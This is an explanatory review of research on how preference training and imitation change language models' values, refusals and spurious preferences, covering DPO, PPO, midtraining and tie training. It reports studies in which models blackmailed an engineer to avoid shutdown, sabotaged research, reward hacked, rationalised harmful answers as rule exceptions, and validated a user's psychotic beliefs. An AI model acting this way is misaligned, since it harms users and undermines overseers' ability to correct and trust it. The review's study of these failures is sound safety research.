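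Four base models from the Llama and Qwen families were first trained by imitation on one of two data sets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a language model. Both are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, but they also changed the models' stances. On immigration, Llama-3-3B's neutral share rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and support rose by 15 points.

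The researchers then trained these models further on two popular collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO and two other methods:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning method traditionally used in RLHF. The researchers trained its reward model on the same pairs.
- SimPO is a pairwise method without a reference model. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and aims for a fixed lead for the preferred one.

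Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training changed the models' values little or not at all. On the three topics they report for UltraFeedback, no share moved by more than 13 points with DPO. Their conclusion fits SimPO less well, because SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

The order of the stages may explain part of the difference, because imitation came first and turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. WildChat also supplied about 256,000 training examples, while each preference dataset had 61,000 pairs. The study therefore doesn't show that imitation is inherently better at setting values.

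### Pairs that take the same side

Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same stance and differ only in style or tone. They call the difference in stance the value gap. DPO largely cancels out whatever the two answers share, so such pairs teach style rather than stance.

To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from the same two collections and had a larger Qwen model write one answer in favour and one against. They labelled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows how far Llama-3-3B moved towards the preferred stance after its WildChat training, averaged over the 11 topics.

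| Method | Change in support when pairs favoured support | Change in opposition when pairs favoured opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | +5 points |
| SimPO | +17 points | +1 point |
| DPO | +42 points | +49 points |

DPO moved the model strongly in both directions. On abortion, training on the same answers raised support by 84 points or opposition by 90, depending on how they were labelled. This is good evidence that the standard preference pairs, rather than DPO itself, had limited the earlier changes.

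The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they saw larger changes when they weakened the penalty. But they followed the usual recommendations for each method and used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, so some of DPO's lead may come from larger training steps.

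The experiment also had no run in which the model imitated only the supporting answers or only the opposing ones. It shows that pairs must differ in a value to change that value, but not that the rejected answers were necessary. The test questions covered the same 11 topics as the pairs, so the experiment measured near transfer.

### Why DPO changed Olmo's values

The other group studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training. The test used almost 44,000 requests, each putting two of 265 values in conflict. A judging model rated how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers ranked all the values from these ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.

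The ranking of values changed most during the second round of SFT and DPO. It changed less during the first round of SFT, which taught the model to reason, and least during reinforcement learning, where a program checked the answers. The second round of SFT moved safety-related values such as age-appropriateness up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down. During DPO, for example, the model learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs.

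The two studies measured different things, and a ranking can change a lot while a model's stance on immigration stays the same. Standard pairs may also have a small gap on political issues and a large one on other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding needless warnings, from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A language model then judged which answer in each public preference pair better expressed each value. It found a clear difference on at least one value in 93% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 86% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

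With 66 values, a difference on at least one is easy to find. Such a difference has little effect if some pairs favour the value and others oppose it, because the training steps then largely cancel out. Experiments on Olmo showed signs of this cancellation. Running DPO on only the half of a data set that pushed the model away from safety made it even less safe than training on the whole set did. Likewise, imitating only the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than imitating all of it.

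### Refusing dangerous requests

Safety training gives a clearer test of transfer, because researchers can check whether a model refuses kinds of dangerous request it did not see in training. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on LLaMA-7B, an older model, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. After SFT on general instructions, they trained copies of the model with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general and safety data. The safety data had about 10,800 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer.

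They also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. The table shows how often each method gave a harmful answer to a dangerous request. The models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF but not on the other two collections.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
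| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Training with DPO or PPO generalized best to unfamiliar requests without making models refuse everything. DPO models wrongly refused at most 2.2% of the time, and PPO models at most 5.2%. A language model judged the responses, but it agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the harmful-answer labels they checked.

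ORPO was the weakest of the four methods that trained the model on safety data. It was 7 points worse than DPO on the familiar requests and 43 points worse on DataAdvisor. Janiak and colleagues suggest that its imitation term may be responsible, although the same term probably protected ORPO in the code-completion experiment. But ORPO also works without a reference model, and its learning rate here was eight times that of DPO, so the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

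The comparison also can't show what the rejected answers contributed. The SFT model had seen no safety data, so its high rate of harmful answers doesn't measure how well a model would do after imitating the safe ones. ORPO can't serve as the imitation baseline either, because it trains against rejected answers as DPO does. A fair test would need another copy of the model, trained only to imitate the safe answers from the same pairs.

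Choosing the best of 16 answers still gave harmful answers to 74% of the DataAdvisor requests, although the same method beat RLHF at summarizing in a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. PPO reached 2% with the same reward model, so the likely problem is that all 16 answers to many requests were harmful, leaving no good answer to choose.

### A perfect score and no refusals

DPO can also fail to teach refusals at all. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to use it on Brazilian Portuguese models with 1.7 billion parameters. In the most informative attempt, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had actually given. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal higher in practically every pair, with an average margin of 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 new dangerous requests. It apparently didn't refuse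 any of the four training requests they checked either, so it had failed to learn the behaviour rather than failed to transfer it.

Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the result, because the refusals had become more likely. Their average score, β log(π/π_ref), was 0.85. With β = 0.1, a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely as before, and the harmful answer about a sixth as likely. As in the pirate experiment, an answer that starts out rare enough stays rare even after such an increase. Menezes and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the model's strong tendency to comply, which determines the first word of its answer before the rest of the refusal can have any effect.

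A DPO margin has no maximum, so they are wrong to call theirs perfect. A pair with a margin of 1.03 still has a loss of 0.30, compared with 0.69 at the start of training, and the run lasted only 153 steps. More training might have changed the model's behaviour.

Imitation succeeded on the next version of the model. After training on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to legitimate requests and 1,700 general examples, the model refused 97.2% of 218 new dangerous requests, up from 1–3%. DPO had failed on this version too, but it used about 28,400 ready-made pairs from other sources, so the two methods used different training answers.

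The LLaMA model was in a better position to benefit from DPO. Before its safety training, it already avoided giving harmful answers to about 80% of the familiar dangerous requests, so DPO could strengthen behaviour it often showed. It also trained for five passes over a much larger data set.

The Portuguese experiments also show that imitation can teach a model when not to refuse. When general examples made up 10% of the data, the model wrongly refused 11 of 34 legitimate requests. When they made up half, it wrongly refused only two. Its refusals of dangerous requests fell slightly, from all 16 to 14. Like the bank's good answers about commission-free products, the general examples showed the model where the behaviour should stop without showing it any mistakes.

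### What training on one value does to the others

Liu and colleagues tested a more distant form of transfer than refusing new dangerous requests. They trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families on 49 values, one at a time, with both DPO and SFT, and measured how training on one value affected the others.

They tested the results in 11,188 situations that brought two values into conflict. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. A judging model scored how well each response fitted a value, from 0 to 1. If a is the average score for the second value before training on the first, and a′ is the score afterwards, the effect of the first value on the second is

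G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

An increase from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so G is 0.5. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 is half the original score, so G is −0.5.

Training closed 26% to 42% of the gap on the trained value, depending on the model and method. It also affected other values, though less strongly. With DPO on Qwen-3-8B, the average absolute effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others. In the worst case, training on one value cut the model's score on another by 79%. Training on a value can therefore change behaviour far beyond its examples, sometimes for the worse.

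Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. In one method, the model writes some answers that express a value and others that go against it. The researchers average the model's internal activity for each set and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting list of numbers represents the value. If two values have similar lists, training on one should also strengthen the other.

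The best methods of this kind achieved a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for comparing written definitions of the values. Any method based on similarity could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for spotting likely side effects, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

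The study is also the broadest comparison of how values spread after DPO and after SFT. Liu and colleagues calculated how closely the pattern of effects in one set of runs matched the pattern in another:

| Runs compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| DPO on two different base models | 0.91 |
| SFT on two different base models | 0.90 |
| DPO and SFT | 0.65 |

The correlation between DPO and SFT was just as low when both methods started from the same base model. The training method therefore affected which values rose or fell together more than the model's developer or size did.

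However, the two kinds of training differed in more than the rejected answers. For DPO, the researchers selected 4,000 existing preference pairs for each value, while for SFT another language model wrote 5,000 new prompts and good answers. DPO also started from models already fine-tuned on value-neutral data, while SFT started from the base models. The correlations measure whether the same values moved together, not which method made a value generalize further. Training the same value-neutral models to imitate only the preferred answers from the 49 sets of pairs would answer that question.

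### Values under pressure

Liu and colleagues also tested how well trained values hold up after an answer violates them. They used DPO to train Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated one of the trained values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user reply "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to violate them.

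Models trained on values with similar internal representations were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written definitions did not reliably predict robustness (0.12). Developers might therefore get more stable behaviour by choosing values that the model represents similarly. All 64 models learned through DPO, so the experiment does not show whether imitation would have made the same values more fragile.

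To study robustness, OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations in fields such as healthcare, education and law to a model's usual training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, flattery, cheating on tasks and similar behaviour.

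The behaviour also spread between fields. Training only on health conversations improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Training without any health or science conversations also improved results on health tests. Harmful prompts affected the model much less than the version without this training, and its traits were harder to undo with further training on harmful data. The model still followed useful instructions as well as before, which suggests that it had not just become harder to steer in general.

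This is some of the best evidence that a disposition can carry over from one type of task to another. It is weak evidence about negative examples, because the comparison model did not train on the added conversations. The improvement could come from the subject of those conversations, from practice on the model's own answers, or from the lower rewards for bad answers. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by training another copy of the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers from the same conversations.

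## Training on reasons instead of rejected answers, 2026

The main alternative to training on rejected answers is to have the model imitate good answers that include the reasons they are right. The bank's adviser, for example, would disclose its commission and add that customers should know when the bank profits from its advice.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method to try to stop Claude from resorting to blackmail. In 2025, the company had found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

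### Good conduct with and without its reasons

Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misconduct rate of 22% across three tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then had Claude respond to thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave, and trained the model to imitate them. The average rate fell only to 15%.

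For another set of responses, the researchers added an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI and to work openly within established rules, then removed it before training. Claude also resisted the temptation in these responses, but reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training the model to imitate them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when every data set had 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

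The reasons may not explain the whole effect either. In one sample response, the instruction also led Claude to plan to document the problem and raise it through proper channels, so its conduct may have been better too. In a sample written without the instruction, Claude already explained that it refused to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore tests the effect of fuller ethical reasoning, rather than the effect of giving any reasons at all.

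### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

In the most efficient training data, the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences that act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

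Imitating 3 million tokens (word fragments) of such advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests took about 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The first result is far transfer, because the model learned by advising people in conversations, while the tests had it act for itself through software tools.

Training on the advice also worked better on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there. The larger set of these scenarios apparently included the fuller reasoning, so including reasons may not be enough if all the examples describe the same kind of situation.

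Kutasov and colleagues also tested which steps in writing the advice mattered. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as before training, even though an earlier instruction had encouraged responses in line with the constitution. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

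None of these runs trained the model against rejected answers to the same prompts. The researchers say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but they give no figures. The study shows that imitation can transfer much further with better answers, but it doesn't show that reasons work better than negative examples.

### A sentence about boxes

A much simpler experiment shows more clearly how a stated reason might work. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate solutions to 150 mathematics problems. Each solution ended with the final answer in a box. They asked the trained model for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to mathematics, and counted how often it boxed its answer.

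In other runs, they added the same sentence to the start of every training solution:

| Opening sentence in training | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
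| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The statement about boxes made the behaviour transfer almost everywhere, but a sentence that never mentions boxes produced much of the same effect. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain this, though they suggest that the word "problems" might lead the model to treat every request as an exercise with a formatted answer.

The probabilities show how the statement could help. If r is the reason and y the rest of the answer, the probability of writing both is

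π(r, y | x) = π(r | x) · π(y | x, r)

Imitation raises both factors, so the model learns to write the reason and to act on it. The model in the third row of the table had no direct training on the boxed answer, yet it boxed its answers. Once it had written that it uses boxes, it mostly did so. Inserting that statement at the start of an answer at test time also made boxes more likely.

If the reason works by appearing in the answer, its benefit may disappear when the model has nowhere to write it. Suppose the bank's adviser writes its reason in 90% of mortgage letters, and discloses the commission in 95% of the letters with the reason and 20% of those without it. Overall, it discloses the commission in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% of the letters. On a form with no room for a reason, the rate might be only 20%.

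The boxing experiment measures only how far the behaviour spreads. The stated rule applies to every answer, and the test counts every box as a success, even one around a gift idea. De la Fuente and Conmy also gave six larger models conditional instructions at test time, such as to box only mathematical answers. The models followed the positive part of these instructions more reliably than the restriction. This is not direct evidence about training, but it suggests that stating where a behaviour should stop may not be enough to stop it there.

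### Reasons for richer behaviour

The same researchers trained models to give weight to animal suffering, using two versions of the training answers. Both versions gave the same advice, but one supported it with reasons about animal welfare and the other with practical reasons, such as that moving a spider outdoors avoids a mess. Models trained on the welfare reasons later expressed more concern for animals than those trained on the practical reasons.

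This result follows partly from how it was measured. The judge scored how much concern for animals an answer expressed, and the practical versions had that concern removed. Comparing the actions the models recommend would be a better test. More usefully, the model trained on moral reasons did not bring up animals in answers about programming or scientific facts. It had learned, to some extent, when not to mention them without seeing any rejected answers.

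Reasons written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger behaviour than reasons the model wrote itself, but they also lowered its score on a difficult science test more. The larger drop resembles the damage from unfamiliar answers in the comparisons with reinforcement learning.

### Learning the reasons before the behaviour

Developers can also teach a model the reasons for a behaviour before showing it any examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues did this by training models on synthetic documents about a specification, which sets out how a model should behave and may explain why. This midtraining stage comes between general training on text and fine-tuning on good answers.

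De la Fuente and Conmy tested two of Li and colleagues' models in scenarios where a model could let someone die or leak information. The original Qwen3-32B did so in roughly 40% to 46% of trials, compared with 12.3% after imitation alone and 4.3% after midtraining followed by imitation. With midtraining, leaks fell from 20% to zero, but the rate of letting someone die rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

Midtraining also made the behaviour more durable. The researchers continued training both models on harmless, unrelated answers. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained model. They ran this comparison only once.

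These results show that the documents helped, but not that the reasons in them did. Li and colleagues compared rules alone with the same rules plus the values behind them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it.

Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from explanations in their own experiment. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the resulting models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems.

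After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and the models with a constitution to 60%. By 120 steps the rates were about the same, and the reasons behind the rules made little difference. Learning to reason about rules had apparently also made the models with a constitution better at finding excuses. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

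This is a weak test of good reasons. In the third version, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is a strange reason to refuse to help make a weapon. All three models were also trained on answers that considered the constitution, so even the one with bare rules was trained on ethical reasoning. The experiment measured resistance to rewards for bad behaviour, not transfer to new situations.

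*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar limit after training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour after the model learned to exploit its rewards.

### Two studies of training on documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested whether documents about well-behaved AI improve later behaviour, with different results. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, some of which explained the characters' reasons. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

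OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested a model similar in size to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action, another on 230,000 about systems that chose the wrong one, and a third on neither. The documents explained why the AI avoided the other action. All three copies then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

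The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst. In conversations, these two copies usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without documents. On tasks that required independent action, the three copies did not differ significantly overall.

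In the conversations, the subject of the documents may therefore have mattered more than which action they favoured. Similarly, part of the gain from DPO in the introspection experiment remained after researchers shuffled the labels. However, OpenAI found that the documents about good behaviour helped more on its blackmail test, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

The two companies used different documents, and Anthropic then trained on conversations that included some safety data. The OpenAI study shows that documents containing reasons don't always produce far transfer, but it can't show whether the reasons or something else caused the failure.

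### Preference pairs followed by self-description

Some developers combine rejected answers with explanations. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small models 11 characters, such as loving, sarcastic or deliberately harmful, and described each in about ten first-person statements.

Training began with DPO. A larger model, with the statements in its instructions, wrote the preferred answers. The model in training wrote the rejected answers to the same prompts without seeing the statements. The researchers also added a small imitation term for the preferred answers.

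The resulting model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography covering its beliefs and values, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The final stage trained the model to imitate these texts, with no rejected answers. In them, the model often described what the pairs had only demonstrated.

To see what the final stage added, the researchers gave each model an out-of-character answer from before training and asked it to "Tell me more", as Liu and colleagues later did with their test of values. A separate program then tried to recognize the character from the reply. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, is in the first two rows:

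| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Recognition after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| How often a judge found the model with both stages more coherent | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Adding the self-descriptions clearly improved results over DPO alone, but it also increased the amount of training and included the longer conversations that the test required. Maiya and colleagues did not try replacing DPO with imitation of the preferred answers, so the results don't show whether the rejected answers were necessary. Lambert, a co-author, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that giving a model a character is easy but making the data match the developer's intentions is hard. Dhoot and colleagues later trained risk aversion from a written constitution without preference pairs.

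### How a reason can contain a contrast

A preference pair doesn't show which difference between its answers matters. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one choice can be compatible with several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A written explanation can identify the right reason.

A reason can also replace several examples. A near miss left four of the adviser's eight possible rules, but "I am telling you this because the bank earns a commission" leaves only one, if the learner understands the sentence and treats the commission as the only condition. The word "because" implies that the adviser would have acted differently without a commission, so the learner can infer a near miss without being shown one.

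The contrast between preferred and rejected answers is often explicit. Kutasov and colleagues say their best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. In one response to the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice considered five options. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and gossip about the engineer as unethical, then concluded that it should accept its shutdown.

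However, naming the alternatives cannot be all that matters, because the scenarios in the first experiment already contained a tempting wrong action, yet imitating refusals had little effect until the responses included fuller reasoning. People also seem to benefit from both comparison and explanation, since students did best when they heard the principle after comparing cases.

DPO would train the model against hiding the commission, whereas imitating "I could hide the commission, but that would mislead you" makes the whole sentence more likely, including the mention of hiding it. The model has to learn from the meaning of the second half that it shouldn't hide the commission. It may not learn this, since De la Fuente and Conmy cite evidence that models can fail to learn negations in their training data. Misconduct still fell in Anthropic's experiment.

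In mathematics, training models to imitate critiques can work better than training them to imitate good answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to write critiques of incorrect solutions. With training texts of similar length, these models averaged 55.2%, compared with 50.4% after ordinary imitation. But each critique involves both a wrong answer and an explanation of the error, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

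Reasons can also be combined with rejected answers. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added machine-written explanations to preference pairs. The models needed less data and became less prone to wordiness and invented facts. The explanations may have reduced wordiness by helping the models ignore accidental differences in length between the paired answers.

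### An experiment to separate reasons from contrast

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) varied only the critique, keeping the problems, wrong answers and corrected answers the same. The critique either identified the actual error, came from an unrelated problem, or was a fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. On one set of school mathematics problems, the models trained on the three versions scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, but the original model already scored 85.3%, so there was little room for a difference.

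The same approach would work for the bank's adviser. Every training letter would recommend the same fund and disclose the same commission, followed by a different sentence in each version:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Filler | "This is one of many questions about savings." |
| Reason without an alternative | "You should know this because it gives the bank an interest in the sale." |
| Alternative without a reason | "I could have left this out, but I have included it." |
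| Reason and alternative | "Leaving this out would hide the bank's interest in the sale." |

For each version, the experimenter would train one copy of the model by imitation and another by DPO, using sentences of similar length by the same writer. For DPO, the rejected letters would also need an added sentence, such as a poor excuse for omitting the commission. Otherwise the pairs would also teach the model to prefer letters with an extra sentence.

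If training on letters with only a reason transferred as well as training on letters with both a reason and an alternative, an explicit contrast would be unnecessary. If letters with only an alternative did just as well, the benefit would come from contrast. Comparing imitation with DPO within each version would show whether a rejected letter still adds anything once the good letter includes a reason.

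The tests should include products with no commission, to catch false disclosures, and forms with no space for an explanation. They should score what the adviser does rather than how well it explains itself. If training on reasons helps only when the adviser can write its reasons down, testing only on letters would make the effect look broader than it is.

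## Accidental features of the preferred answer, and training on ties, 2026

Because DPO reinforces every difference between the two answers in a pair, it also rewards accidental ones, such as greater length. Reward models have the same weakness and, according to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, can reach high scores by exploiting length, an agreeable tone or flattery. Researchers call these features spurious because they occur with good answers in training but don't make them good.

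Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that correct labels and enough data would not stop a model from learning accidental features of the preferred answer. Their argument is the strongest theoretical objection to relying on contrast between good and bad answers.

### How length earns credit

The argument uses the log-linear model from earlier, with its fixed features, and assumes that true quality depends on some of them and not on the spurious ones. In that model, the DPO step for a pair with margin m is

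β σ(−m) Δ

where Δ lists the differences in features between the preferred and the rejected answer. The argument also assumes that margins stay small, so that σ(−m) is close to ½ − m/4. The weights stop changing when the average step is zero, which happens when

average of mΔ = 2 × average of Δ

Since m = β(w · Δ), where w is the change in the weights since the start of training, these equations are linear in w.

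Suppose the bank adviser's letters have two features, how clearly they disclose the commission and how long they are. Let d and l be the preferred letter's lead on each, in units that make the averages of d² and l² equal to 1. Clearer letters tend to be longer, so let the average of d × l be 0.8. Then

w_d + 0.8 w_l = (2/β) × average of d

0.8 w_d + w_l = (2/β) × average of l

If the preferred letter leads by an average of 0.1 on clarity and β is 0.1, the final weights depend on its average lead in length:

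| Average lead in length | Weight on clarity | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| 0.08 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 1.56 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the weight on length is more than a third of the weight on clarity, so training would favour a letter that is three units longer but one unit less clear than another. More data of the same kind would not help, because the weights depend only on averages, which a larger sample just estimates more precisely. The weight on length causes mistakes only when longer letters are no longer the clearer ones, for example on a form where a clear disclosure takes one line. The same equations apply to an RLHF reward model, with β = 1 and no reference model.

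In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write that DPO and RLHF make a model give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with no wrong labels and unlimited data. The theorem is weaker, because it shows only that a correlated feature "generically" gets some weight. This allows exceptions where two effects cancel exactly, as in the middle row of the table.

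This exception applies when raters respond only to clarity and length rises in proportion to clarity, because the average lead in length is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and length gets no weight. With unlimited data, length also gets no weight if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and judge only clarity, because DPO is then fitting the formula that produced the labels. Correlation with quality is therefore not enough for a spurious feature to keep its weight. The results in the other two rows require something more, such as raters who are themselves influenced by length, or a less regular relationship between length and clarity.

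A spurious feature can also keep its weight because training stops too soon. At the first step every margin is zero, so each weight moves in proportion to its feature's average lead. Even in the middle row, then, the first step raises the weight on length by 80% as much as it raises the weight on clarity. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula and ignored the spurious features. The weight on those features still rose at first, then drifted down, and was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. DPO runs on language models can be much shorter; the Portuguese refusal experiment ran for 153 steps.

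### Pairs with no better answer

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. The developer adds ties to the ordinary pairs, either choosing the preferred answer in each tie at random or including the tie twice, once in each order. The DPO loss stays the same.

Consider two letters that disclose the same commission in the same words, although one has three extra paragraphs. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the long letter. If the pair appears in both orders, its total loss is

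−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

| Margin m | Loss when the label favours the long letter | Loss when it favours the short letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 |

The total is the same for m and −m and is lowest at a margin of zero. At m = 1, the label favouring the long letter pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27, while the label favouring the short letter pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The label that contradicts the model's current preference always has the stronger effect, so the preference shrinks. The two letters disclose the commission equally clearly, so only the weight on length changes.

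Suppose the bank adds ties to the pairs in the last row of the earlier table until ties make up 30% of the data, and the squared difference in length between tied answers averages 5. The weight on length falls from 0.56 to 0.08, and the weight on clarity rises from 1.56 to 1.94 because length now accounts for less of the preference. The bank still needs the ordinary pairs, since the ties don't teach the model that clear disclosure is good.

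Moya and colleagues also give a formula for how much ties help. If α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and τ are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties, the spurious weight shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

With 30% ties, the limit is 70% if ties vary as much as ordinary pairs (τ = λ) and 32% if they vary five times as much (τ = 5λ). A few ties with large differences can therefore lower the limit more than many ties with small ones. The formula assumes that the spurious features vary equally in every direction, and it needs a further condition to rule out ties that would strengthen the spurious signal.

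DPO measures margins relative to a reference model, so a margin of zero means that training has not changed the ratio between the two letters' probabilities. If the model already wrote the long letter three times as often as the short one, the tie preserves that ratio. Ties can therefore stop DPO from adding a preference for length but can't remove one the model already had. In a reward model, which has no reference, a margin of zero means that the two letters get equal scores.

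### A shortcut that more data did not fix

The features of a real network are not fixed, so Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network that scores answers. They generated artificial answers with genuine and spurious features, then scrambled the features together so that the network's inputs didn't separate the two kinds. When they tested the network, they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality.

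The network chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, even as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% with at least 32,000 pairs. Ties had little effect on small data sets, and they did not reduce accuracy when the correlation stayed the same.

This result is better evidence for the practical warning than for the theorem. One of the spurious features tracked quality with much less noise than the genuine features (0.15 compared with 1.0), so relying on it was a good way to predict the training labels. The theorem instead assumes that the genuine features completely determine quality. The experiment may be closer to real life, though, because raters can often judge an answer's appearance more easily than its quality.

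### Choosing hotels

The main language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. The model read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training.

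Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties, which were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In an informative tie, one randomly chosen hotel had the best irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant details followed the small difference in quality, so they differed little between the two hotels.

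| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties, all informative | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 30% ties, about a tenth of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
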